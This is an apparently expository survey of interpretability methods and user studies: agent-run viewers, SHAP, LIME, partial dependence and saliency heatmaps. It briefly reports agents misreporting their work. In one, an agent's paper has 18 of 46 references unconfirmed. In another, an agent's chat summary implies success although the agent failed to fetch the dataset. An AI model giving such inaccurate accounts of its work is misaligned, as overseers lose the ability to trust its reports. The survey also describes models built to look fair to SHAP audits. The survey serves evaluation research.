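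*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a viewer from the UK AI Security Institute, combines both approaches. It places a run on a timeline with one position for each output of the main agent. Some layers show recorded facts, such as messages from the human operator, tokens used and the launch of sub-agents (helpers that the main agent instructs). Other layers show a language model's judgement of what the agent was doing, using categories the evaluators define beforehand. Each label links to the transcript so a reviewer can check it.

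In the worked example, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to invent a method for detecting harmful changes in a model's input data and write a research paper about it. The agent launched 79 sub-agents, and together they generated about 13 million tokens. The timeline begins with a long stretch of sorting out permissions and tools. Writing and reviewing the manuscript took roughly three quarters of the tokens, while devising a solution took about 22,000. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs are labelled "hypothesising". A separate check failed to confirm 18 of the 46 references in the agent's paper, compared with 4 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same problem.

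The reference check compares citations with public databases, but the activity labels depend on the judge, which was also Claude Opus 4.7. The judge labelled every output five times and gave 82 percent of them the same research label each time. Transect shows the disagreements as a grey strip under the labels. Pilditch and colleagues point out that consistent labels can still be wrong, and they had no human labels for comparison. Each output gets only one main label, so the judge may have missed hypotheses that the agent formed while doing something else. The timeline also doesn't show why the agent did so little work on ideas. To find out, evaluators would have to change the agent's tools or instructions and run it again.

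This is a single worked case, but researchers have tested two similar viewers on users. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people factual questions about agent runs. With AgentGUI, they averaged 90 seconds per question and got 93 percent right, compared with 145 seconds and 80 percent with an existing dashboard. The group was small. The questions also came with hints about where to look, so the study measured how quickly people find facts, not how well they notice problems.

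*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws an agent's run as a tree that includes the directions the agent considered and dropped. The 14 researchers in the study found the agent's decisions much easier to understand with the tree than with a chat log, even though the log contained the same dropped directions. The study measured the participants' impressions, not whether they judged the runs correctly. Six of them then used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One had understood from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, but then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

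## How inputs affect outputs: SHAP, LIME and single-variable curves

The What-If Tool can vary one input variable and plot the model's output as a curve. Other tools average such curves over a dataset, or summarize each variable's effect as a bar. Most of these tools don't need a model's weights or activations, so they work on any model that can be run on chosen inputs. Their plots therefore show how the output depends on the inputs, but not how the model computes it.

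### Curves for one variable at a time

The What-If Tool's curves are ceteris-paribus ("other things equal") curves: each one varies a single variable for one person. For variable j, the curve is

cⱼ(z) = f(x with variable j set to z)

Here f is the model, x is the person's full set of input variables, and z runs over the possible values of variable j. The earlier loan applicant scored 0.73 with an income of $50,000 and a debt of $10,000. Their income curve is flat at 0.38 up to $20,000, then rises and crosses the approval threshold of 0.5 at $30,000. If their debt were $20,000, the curve would stay flat up to $40,000 and cross the threshold at $50,000. A single income curve can't show this shift because it holds debt fixed.

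A partial dependence curve averages the ceteris-paribus curves of all n records in a dataset:

Pⱼ(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ with variable j set to z)

A partial dependence curve shows the average effect of one input over the whole dataset, but opposite effects can cancel out, for example when a longer loan term helps half the applicants and harms the rest. Some tools draw all the individual curves in one plot so that users can see such differences.

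A model with two yes/no variables is small enough to compare the methods by hand. Suppose x₁ is 1 if an applicant has a steady job and x₂ is 1 if the applicant has savings. Two lenders use different models, with these scores:

| Steady job (x₁) | Savings (x₂) | Interacting model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

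In the additive model, a job always adds 0.4 to the output and savings always add 0.3. In the other model, a job adds 0.3 for someone without savings and 0.5 for someone with them. When the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, statisticians call it an interaction. For an applicant who has both a job and savings, the ceteris-paribus curves show that losing the job lowers the output by 0.5 in the interacting model and by 0.4 in the additive one.

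### LIME: a linear model fitted near one input

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model near one input with a simpler model, usually a linear one. The software makes altered copies z₁, z₂ and so on of the input, and runs the model on each. It gives each copy a weight πₖ, which is larger for copies closer to the original, and then finds the coefficients w that minimize

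Σₖ πₖ × (f(zₖ) − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼzₖⱼ)²

Each coefficient wⱼ becomes a bar in the chart. The bars can depend on how quickly the weights fall with distance. Suppose the software explains the score of 0.9 using the four combinations in the table as its copies. With equal weights, the bars for job and savings are 0.4 and 0.3 in both models. If the software divides a copy's weight by four for each changed variable, the interacting model's bars become 0.46 and 0.36, and the additive model's stay the same. As the neighbourhood narrows, the interacting model's bars approach its ceteris-paribus changes of 0.5 and 0.4.

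### Shapley values: shares of one prediction

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a formula for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Attribution methods treat the input variables as the players and the model's output as the payoff. They first need a value v(S) for every set S of variables, meaning the output when only the variables in S are "present". The Shapley value of variable j is then

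φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where d is the number of variables, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. This is the same as adding the variables one by one in every possible order and averaging the change that occurs when j arrives.

Two variables can be added in only two orders. The baseline is an applicant with no job and no savings, so an absent variable has the value 0. If the job comes first, it raises the interacting model's score from 0.2 to 0.5, an increase of 0.3. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.4 to 0.9, an increase of 0.5. The job's Shapley value is the average of these increases, 0.4. Savings add 0.2 when they come first and 0.4 when they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.3. The two Shapley values add up to 0.7, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.9 and the baseline score of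 0.2.

The additive model has the same Shapley values, 0.4 and 0.3. Its chart would also start at 0.2 and end at 0.9, so a reader could not tell the two models apart. This is because the formula splits the interaction of 0.2 equally between the two bars. If both lenders approve scores above 0.5 and this applicant spends the savings, the applicant would still be approved under the additive model, with a score of 0.6, but refused under the interacting model, with a score of 0.5.

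| Method, for the applicant with a job and savings | Interacting model: job, savings | Additive model: job, savings |
|---|---|---|
| Ceteris-paribus change from 0 to 1 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.3 |
| Partial dependence change, if all four combinations are equally common | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3 |
| LIME, weights that fall with distance | 0.46, 0.36 | 0.4, 0.3 |
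| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3 |

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the best-known version of the method. It proved that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, a variable that doesn't differ from the baseline must score zero, and a variable's score must not fall if the model changes so that the variable contributes more to every set. Because of the first condition, a waterfall chart can show the scores as coloured bars that lead step by step from a base value to the prediction. A force plot puts the same bars in a single row.

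The proof does not determine which v to use. If the baseline is an applicant who has a job but no savings, the interacting model's bars for the same prediction become 0 for the job and 0.4 for savings. Both charts are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the same point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with a model that multiplies its two inputs. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose a checklist of assumptions that researchers should report with every attribution.

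Computing exact Shapley values for d variables requires a value for each of the 2ᵈ possible subsets, which is over a million when d is 20. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible for more variables. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, samples some of the subsets and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. Its weights would produce the exact Shapley values if the fit included every subset. TreeSHAP can calculate the exact values in a reasonable time for models built from decision trees.

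### When input variables are correlated

All these methods may feed the model inputs that never occur. A ceteris-paribus curve for a 22-year-old applicant might include 30 years in the current job. The training data contains no such person, so this part of the curve shows only how the model extrapolates. Partial dependence and many versions of SHAP have the same problem, because they average the model's outputs over inputs that combine one person's values with other people's. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the inputs used for one such average, and some of them lie well outside the training data.

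For Shapley values, the earlier distinction between setting a variable's value and observing it leads to two definitions of v(S):

Interventional: v(S) = average of f when the variables in S keep this person's values and the others come from random records

Conditional: v(S) = average of f over people who share this person's values for the variables in S

Suppose 40 percent of applicants have both a job and savings, 40 percent have neither, 10 percent have only a job and 10 percent have only savings. The interacting model's average score is then 0.53. For an applicant with both, the two definitions give:

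| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v with neither variable present | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| v with only the job present | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| v with only savings present | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| v with both present | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of the job | 0.21 | 0.195 |
| Shapley value of savings | 0.16 | 0.175 |

The conditional values are closer together because an applicant with savings probably also has a job, so each variable gets some of the other's credit. In the extreme case, a variable the model ignores gets credit, as happened with the two identical records of steady employment.

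Chen and colleagues show the effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The interventional values for body mass index were zero, but the conditional values were not, because it correlates with variables the model uses. Conditional values could therefore help an auditor who suspects that a model is reconstructing a variable its developers deliberately left out, such as ethnicity, although a simpler analysis of correlations might also reveal this.

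Charts labeled "SHAP" can use different definitions of the scores. Lundberg and Lee defined them with conditional averages, but KernelSHAP fills in the missing variables as though they were independent of the rest, which produces interventional values.

### The critique by Kumar and colleagues, and the replies

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that both definitions have serious faults. Conditional values require an estimate of how every set of variables relates to the others, which is a large modelling task in itself. They also depend on which variables the analyst lists. Suppose the conditional values v are 0.2 with nothing known, 0.5 with the job, 0.4 with savings and 0.9 with both, so that the bars are again 0.4 and 0.3. If the analyst adds a third variable that is an exact copy of savings,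 the job's bar grows to 0.43, and savings and the copy get 0.13 each. The predictions are unchanged, but savings now look less than half as important. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could differ in this way if only one included a variable that duplicates a sensitive one.

Interventional values avoid this problem but depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate against real people but behave fairly on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP generates, so the resulting charts make the models look fair.

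Both definitions face other objections. If a model multiplies independent variables that each average zero, every variable gets an equal share of the output. For inputs of 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each bar is about 6.7. An equal split is defensible, because setting any input to its average would make the output zero, but the chart doesn't show that one input is far larger than the others.

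Shapley values can also mislead people about how to change an input to get a better output. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one input and the output 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, compared with an average of 0, so the Shapley value of x is +2. Any change to x would lower the output, because 2 is its maximum, but the person might take the positive value to mean that raising x further would help. A ceteris-paribus curve would show that the output peaks at x = 1.

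Finally, they argue that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that an average over every possible order of variables is an odd answer to that question. They conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of importance, but accept their use in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

Chen and colleagues replied that each of the two definitions suits a different purpose, so having both is not a flaw. Their experiments with loans and genes support this. However, the reply covers only the dispute about correlated variables. It doesn't help a reader who sees bars of 0.4 and 0.3 and wants to know whether the variables interact.

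Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *INSTASHAP* that conditional Shapley values fully describe a model only if it has no interactions between variables. They suggest training a generalized additive model, which is a sum of separate curves, one per variable, and comparing its accuracy with the original model's. If the additive model does as well, SHAP is generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it does much worse, the original model probably relies on interactions that SHAP's bars don't show.

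| Task | Measure | Neural network | Additive model | With some interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly demand for shared bikes | Error (lower is better) | 6.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Type of tree cover | Accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs | Accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

The main interaction in the bike data is that the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day, which is easy to interpret. A model that includes such interactions directly is as accurate as the neural network, and its curves and heatmaps show the whole calculation, so there is little reason to use a neural network and then explain it with SHAP. In the bird photographs, where the variables are patches of the image, even models with interactions between neighbouring patches are much less accurate than a neural network.

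The check is more convincing when it fails than when it succeeds. Two models can be equally accurate and still work differently, so a good additive model doesn't prove that the original is additive. Enouen and Liu's theorems also imply that conditional Shapley values can misrepresent even an additive model when variables are correlated. But they acknowledge that a poor result may only mean that the additive model needs better training.

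Another option is to show the interactions. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe, extends the scores to groups of variables. For the interacting model, it gives 0.3 to the job, 0.2 to savings and 0.2 to the pair. For the additive model, it gives 0.4 to the job, 0.3 to savings and 0 to the pair, so the two charts would differ. They would also be more crowded, because each would need a bar for every pair as well as every variable.

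### Six charts of a biased loan model

Even when the numbers in these charts are right, readers may not understand them. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study of whether they do, surveyed 818 people online. Of these, 608 were beginners in machine learning or had no knowledge of it, and only 22 were experts.

The participants looked at explanations of a model that uses age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex to recommend whether to grant a loan. Kaufman and colleagues trained it on US census data without any fairness constraint. In a test, it approved 24 percent of men and 1.4 percent of women. Each participant saw seven scenarios: three with a man, three with a woman, and one with a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different recommendations.

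In the first part of the study, 438 participants each saw one of six types of chart. Four types give every variable a score: the SHAP waterfall chart, the SHAP force plot, LIME's bar chart and a coloured table from the ELI5 package. The other two were ceteris-paribus curves and Anchors. An anchor is an if-then rule that names conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer, shown with how often the rule holds. For example, the rule might be that if applicants are under 30 and work fewer than 35 hours a week, the model refuses them, whatever their other details.

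After each scenario, participants answered questions about the model's decision, the variable with the most influence, and the direction of each variable's effect. They also rated their trust in the model and answered questions about its fairness. The table shows the average totals over all scenarios.

| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
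| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Kaufman and colleagues compared only the designs of the charts, so these results don't show that LIME's calculation is better than SHAP's. All the charts used the same order of importance and the same contribution values, taken by default from SHAP. Participants found LIME's bar for the predicted probability and its table of the applicant's details helpful.

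The choice of questions could also explain the low scores for curves and Anchors. The questions concerned the size and direction of each variable's influence, which the other four charts show directly. Readers of the curves had to estimate it from how much each line moved. Kaufman and colleagues concede that other questions might have suited the curves better. A question such as "Would this person get the loan with ten more working hours?" would probably have favoured them, because a SHAP bar doesn't show the effect of changing a variable's value.

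Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. The correlation between perceived and actual comprehension was 0.33, so one accounts for only about 11 percent of the variance in the other. When asked what had helped, many named colour and bars, but very few named the base value. This is a concern because the bars in a SHAP chart only have meaning relative to that starting point.

### Why better understanding went with lower trust

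People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues attribute this mainly to perceived bias. In their statistical model, each extra point of comprehension goes with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias goes with 2.35 fewer points of trust. The indirect effect is therefore about −0.63 (0.27 × −2.35). With perceived bias accounted for, the remaining link between comprehension and trust is 0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

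This kind of analysis can't establish causes on its own, because cautious people might both read charts more carefully and trust models less. Kaufman and colleagues therefore ran three experiments, using data from 380 further participants and the earlier group that had seen the ceteris-paribus curves. They report the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

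| Experiment | Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit values | Adding the size and direction of each effect to ceteris-paribus curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model | Replacing the biased model with one that approves similar shares of each sex and age group | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Less visible bias | Using a more complex chart of a model whose behaviour stays the same | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

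The experiment with explicit values shows that changing a chart's design can improve people's understanding of a biased model and reduce their trust in it. In the experiment with the fairer model, trust rose, as it should. Both groups saw a chart that combined the most successful elements of the other charts, so clear charts need not make people distrust every model. The fairer model was slightly less accurate (79.0 percent compared with 81.4 percent).

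In the experiment on less visible bias, one group saw a simplified chart without axes, and the other saw a version that displayed ceteris-paribus curves when the user pointed at a variable. The second group perceived less bias and trusted the model more, although the model was just as unfair and comprehension hardly differed. This is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on such charts, because a company could use it to make a discriminatory model look acceptable without showing false numbers. The versions differed in several ways, so it's unclear which design feature was responsible.

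Self-interest had a larger effect than any of these changes. Participants trusted the model much more when they expected it to approve them or rightly refuse them (d = 1.26). This is only a correlation, but it suggests that trust surveys partly measure whether people like the outcome.

The study supports few conclusions about experts, because 22 people spread over eleven surveys are too few to analyse separately. It also supports few conclusions about large models, because a reader can consider each bar in a chart of five input variables but not in one of thousands of pixels or tokens. Sex is a widely known source of unfairness, and simply seeing it in the list may have made participants suspicious. Some called even the fairer model discriminatory because it listed sex and age. People might not notice a subtler bias in any of the six charts. The study also measured trust through survey answers,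 and people may behave differently when a decision has consequences.

Every participant saw a chart, so the study doesn't measure how much charts help compared with having none. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, had tested a similar question with 796 online participants. They asked which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately, and showed some people SHAP bars and others bars of random length. People with SHAP bars chose correctly 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for people with random bars. With one version of the data, the figures were 52.6 and 49.5 percent, close to guessing. Choosing between models is harder than reading a single chart, but it is closer to what developers use charts for.

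### Data scientists and the same charts

An older study shows that professional experience does not guarantee careful reading of charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and machine learning practitioners at a large technology company, then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Some participants used SHAP charts and others used charts of a generalized additive model.

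For the observation, the researchers hid common problems in census data and in the questions they asked about it. For example, they changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, as though someone had filled in missing values with the average. The charts then showed a spike in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted SHAP partly because it was popular and publicly available.

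In the survey, some participants saw charts with the variable names rearranged so the least important ones appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but did not rate it as significantly less ready for use. Few participants in either group understood the charts. Only 5.6 percent could accurately explain the score axis in a chart of a single prediction, and 1.9 percent could do so for a chart of the whole model. The additive model's charts were easier to read than SHAP's. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

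These results reflect the software and training of 2020, and many data scientists have since become more familiar with SHAP, but a smaller study three years later found similar problems. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested 46 people with experience of machine learning or data science on a model that sorts Boston homes into three price classes. They replaced the variable names with codes because people in a trial run had relied on their prior beliefs about things like crime rates instead of reading the chart. Overall comprehension did not differ significantly between LIME and SHAP. With SHAP, comprehension fell from 8.18 to 5.55 points when the model was less certain of its prediction.

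Part of the trouble was that the SHAP charts stretched to fill the available space, so a variable with a tiny effect could have a long bar if all the other effects were tiny too. Eight participants said the changing scales had misled them. Jalali and colleagues recommend a fixed scale and more examples, especially of the model's mistakes. After participants saw explanations of misclassified and contrasting homes, the number who could identify both the true class and the model's wrong prediction rose from 4 to 15 of the 24 LIME users, and from 7 to 12 of the 22 SHAP users. They were answering the same questions about the same homes for the second time, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

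## Heatmaps that mark the important parts of an image

A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 input variables, far too many for a chart with one bar each. Tools for image models therefore colour each pixel by its score to make a heatmap (or "saliency map"), shown beside the image or on top of it. Grad-CAM is the most popular method, appearing in 57 percent of the 68 user studies of heatmaps reviewed in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024). Two other common methods, the plain gradient and integrated gradients, score the pixels directly.

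### Three ways to compute a heatmap

**The plain gradient** of a pixel is the rate at which the model's score S for a class changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter:

gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Software computes the gradients of all pixels in one backward pass through the network. The heatmap usually shows their size and ignores their sign.

A gradient only describes tiny changes. If the network is already certain of its answer, a slightly brighter pixel may make no difference, even though the pixel helped to produce the answer. **Integrated gradients** avoids this problem by starting from a baseline image x̄, usually a black one, and fading gradually to the real image x. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

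IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). Like Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.

Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and the model's score is S = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) − x₃. The first two pixels are white and the third is black.

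| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The white pixels have a gradient of zero because their sum is already above the cap of 1. As the image fades in from black, they raise the model's score only during the first half of the fade, so each gets a credit of 0.5. The black pixel gets no credit because it doesn't differ from the baseline, although the model uses it. With a white baseline, the black pixel gets all the credit. As in a SHAP chart, the credit depends on the baseline.

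**Grad-CAM** (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) starts inside the network. The last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse grids of activations, A¹, A² and so on, which respond to different patterns in the image. Software computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation and averages these gradients over each grid, which gives the grid a weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image:

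heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

If one grid has an activation of 4 at the top left and a weight of 0.5, the heatmap shows 2 there. If another has an activation of 2 at the bottom right and a weight of −0.25, the total there is −0.5, but the heatmap shows 0 because it leaves out evidence against the class. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have no such final layer. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, instead arranged the activations from the last transformer block by the position of their patches.

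Heatmaps from the plain gradient and integrated gradients depend only on the input–output relation. Computing them requires the network's weights, but two networks that compute the same function get the same heatmap, whatever their internal steps. Either method would give loan model A a different heatmap from model B, which uses the other record of employment, but the same heatmap as model C, which reaches A's output by a different calculation. Grad-CAM also uses the activations of one layer, so its heatmaps can differ between networks with identical outputs, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers produced those activations.

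In some networks, Grad-CAM also adds little information beyond the output. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that if a network only averages its last grids before computing the class score, the underlying map is an exact rearrangement of that score. The map shows where the score came from, but it isn't independent evidence that the score is right.

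### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

If replacing a model's learned weights with random numbers doesn't change a heatmap, the heatmap cannot describe what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this reasoning into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomized a photo classifier's weights in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the heatmaps at each stage with the originals.

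The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps showed no change even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by Grad-CAM's.

With integrated gradients, a bird was still recognizable in the heatmap after several stages of randomization, but the ranking of pixels by signed score had almost no correlation with the original once the top layers were random. This difference arises because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, the bright parts of the image therefore remain visible in the heatmap even if the gradients are noise.

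In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorize the answers. Heatmaps made with integrated gradients still showed recognizable digits, which an analyst could have mistaken for a sensible explanation. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model, produced pictures much like some of the heatmaps. A heatmap that outlines the right object is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to recognize it.

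Later studies found that the result of the randomization test can depend on the images and on the measure of similarity. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted that object and gave a different picture for a random network. On a photo of a single object, an outline may look right whatever the model has learned. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one measure of similarity between a transformer's heatmaps before and after randomization was 0.963 out of 1, which suggests that little had changed. But the overlap between the most important tenth of each map was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

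The test still catches problems in new methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that randomizing the last three layers barely changed how a method called SplitLRP ranked the pixels. But passing is only a minimum requirement. Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass and still be useless for the task at hand.

### Can people predict the model's answers?

The strongest positive result comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which reports experiments with 1,150 online participants. In one, 242 people studied a classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers, and most participants also saw heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. The classifier's answers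 were wrong in half of the examples, so being able to tell wolves from huskies was not enough to predict them.

One of the other two experiments used two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the other used two species of fox that the classifier often confused. Each experiment had about 240 people. The table shows the share of correct predictions after the last round.

| Heatmap during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
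|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| One that ignores the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Grad-CAM improved predictions about wolves and huskies by 21 percentage points. The heatmap that did not depend on the classifier did not improve predictions, so the improvement was not just due to closer attention to the images. The gains for leaves were small, and no method helped with foxes.

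Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which parts of an image a model relies on, but not which features of those parts it uses. A bright patch on the snow is enough to reveal the wolf classifier's rule, but one on a fox's ear doesn't reveal whether the shape or the colour matters. Heatmaps helped people least when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation. A common automated test of faithfulness, which removes the highlighted pixels and measures how far the model's score falls, did not predict which heatmaps helped people.

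The gain was smaller in an experiment with a less obvious rule. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people whether a network would recognize a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples. Those who saw heatmaps of the examples were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for the rest. The result may not apply exactly to the three methods above, because these heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output into shares and passes them back through the network.

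In Müller's review, 55 percent of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation found a benefit, 70 percent found no effect and 30 percent found harm. The figures overlap because many studies had mixed results. Benefits were most consistent when people were looking for a model's faults. Heatmaps rarely helped people classify images themselves, and in one study they led medical experts to see disease in normal images. Müller also warns that heatmaps often increase trust without improving performance. Some researchers still rely on ratings. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, asked 65 graduate students whether a heatmap was sufficient and whether they trusted the model's answer.

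### Finding a misleading cue

The wolf experiment used a cue that is easy to see and guess. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested a harder case with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on a cue the researchers had planted in the training images.

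Without explanations, participants who did not know about the cue gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 4. With heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, the median was 3. The heatmaps seem to have made people more cautious, but they still rated the classifiers at the middle of the scale rather than rejecting them. Warning people about possible cues did not lower the rating further.

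False alarms were a second problem. The researchers also put a hospital tag on hand X-rays and compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag. The plain gradient's similarity to the ideal was 0.65 for a model that relied on the tag, and still 0.56 for a model that ignored it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed a model's reliance on a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about the ability of some explanations to detect unknown cues.

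Heatmaps are easier to interpret when the viewer already knows where to look. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with a classifier trained on images that had a marker in one corner. Its accuracy was 98 percent with the marker and 63 percent without. On marked images, the brightest point of the heatmap fell in that corner 96 percent of the time with the plain gradient and every time with Grad-CAM. On unmarked images, it fell there 56 percent of the time with the plain gradient and 92 percent with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM could expose the classifier's reliance on the marker even when the marker was absent, but a viewer who didn't know about the marker would see a bright spot on an ordinary corner.

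Software can also search for unknown cues by grouping the heatmaps of a whole dataset and picking out unusual groups. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), this technique revealed that a model used photographers' watermarks to recognize horses. A person still has to decide whether an unusual group reflects a fault.

### Chest X-rays from three sites

Hospitals need to know whether a doctor can tell from a heatmap that a particular prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one US hospital. They tested the models on 25,554 images from that hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. 47 to 66 percent of the models' findings were false alarms, depending on the model and site.

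Grad-CAM passed the randomization test on both models. But on a set of Stanford images, its brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline for only 57.5 percent of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1 percent with the transformer. Other radiologists hit the outlined area 88.8 percent of the time.

The researchers then measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and tested whether this measure could separate correct findings from false alarms. A score of 0.5 means the separation is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For the convolutional network, the heatmaps scored 0.484 at the original hospital and 0.618 in Hanoi, while the model's confidence scored 0.646 and 0.685.

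Adding the heatmaps to an error detector based on confidence never improved its score by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse. More concentrated heatmaps were associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital but with fewer in Hanoi, so the rule the detector had learned was wrong there. The study tested one numerical summary of the heatmaps, and a doctor might notice something else in them. Still, a heatmap centred on the chest does not guarantee a correct finding.

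Researchers still treat such heatmaps as reassuring. *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026) presents Grad-CAM heatmaps for the eight cancer cases and eight normal cases with the most confident correct predictions. It takes the bright areas around the prostate as evidence that the model learned relevant anatomy. These sixteen predictions were all correct, so they can't show whether the heatmaps would look different when the model is wrong.

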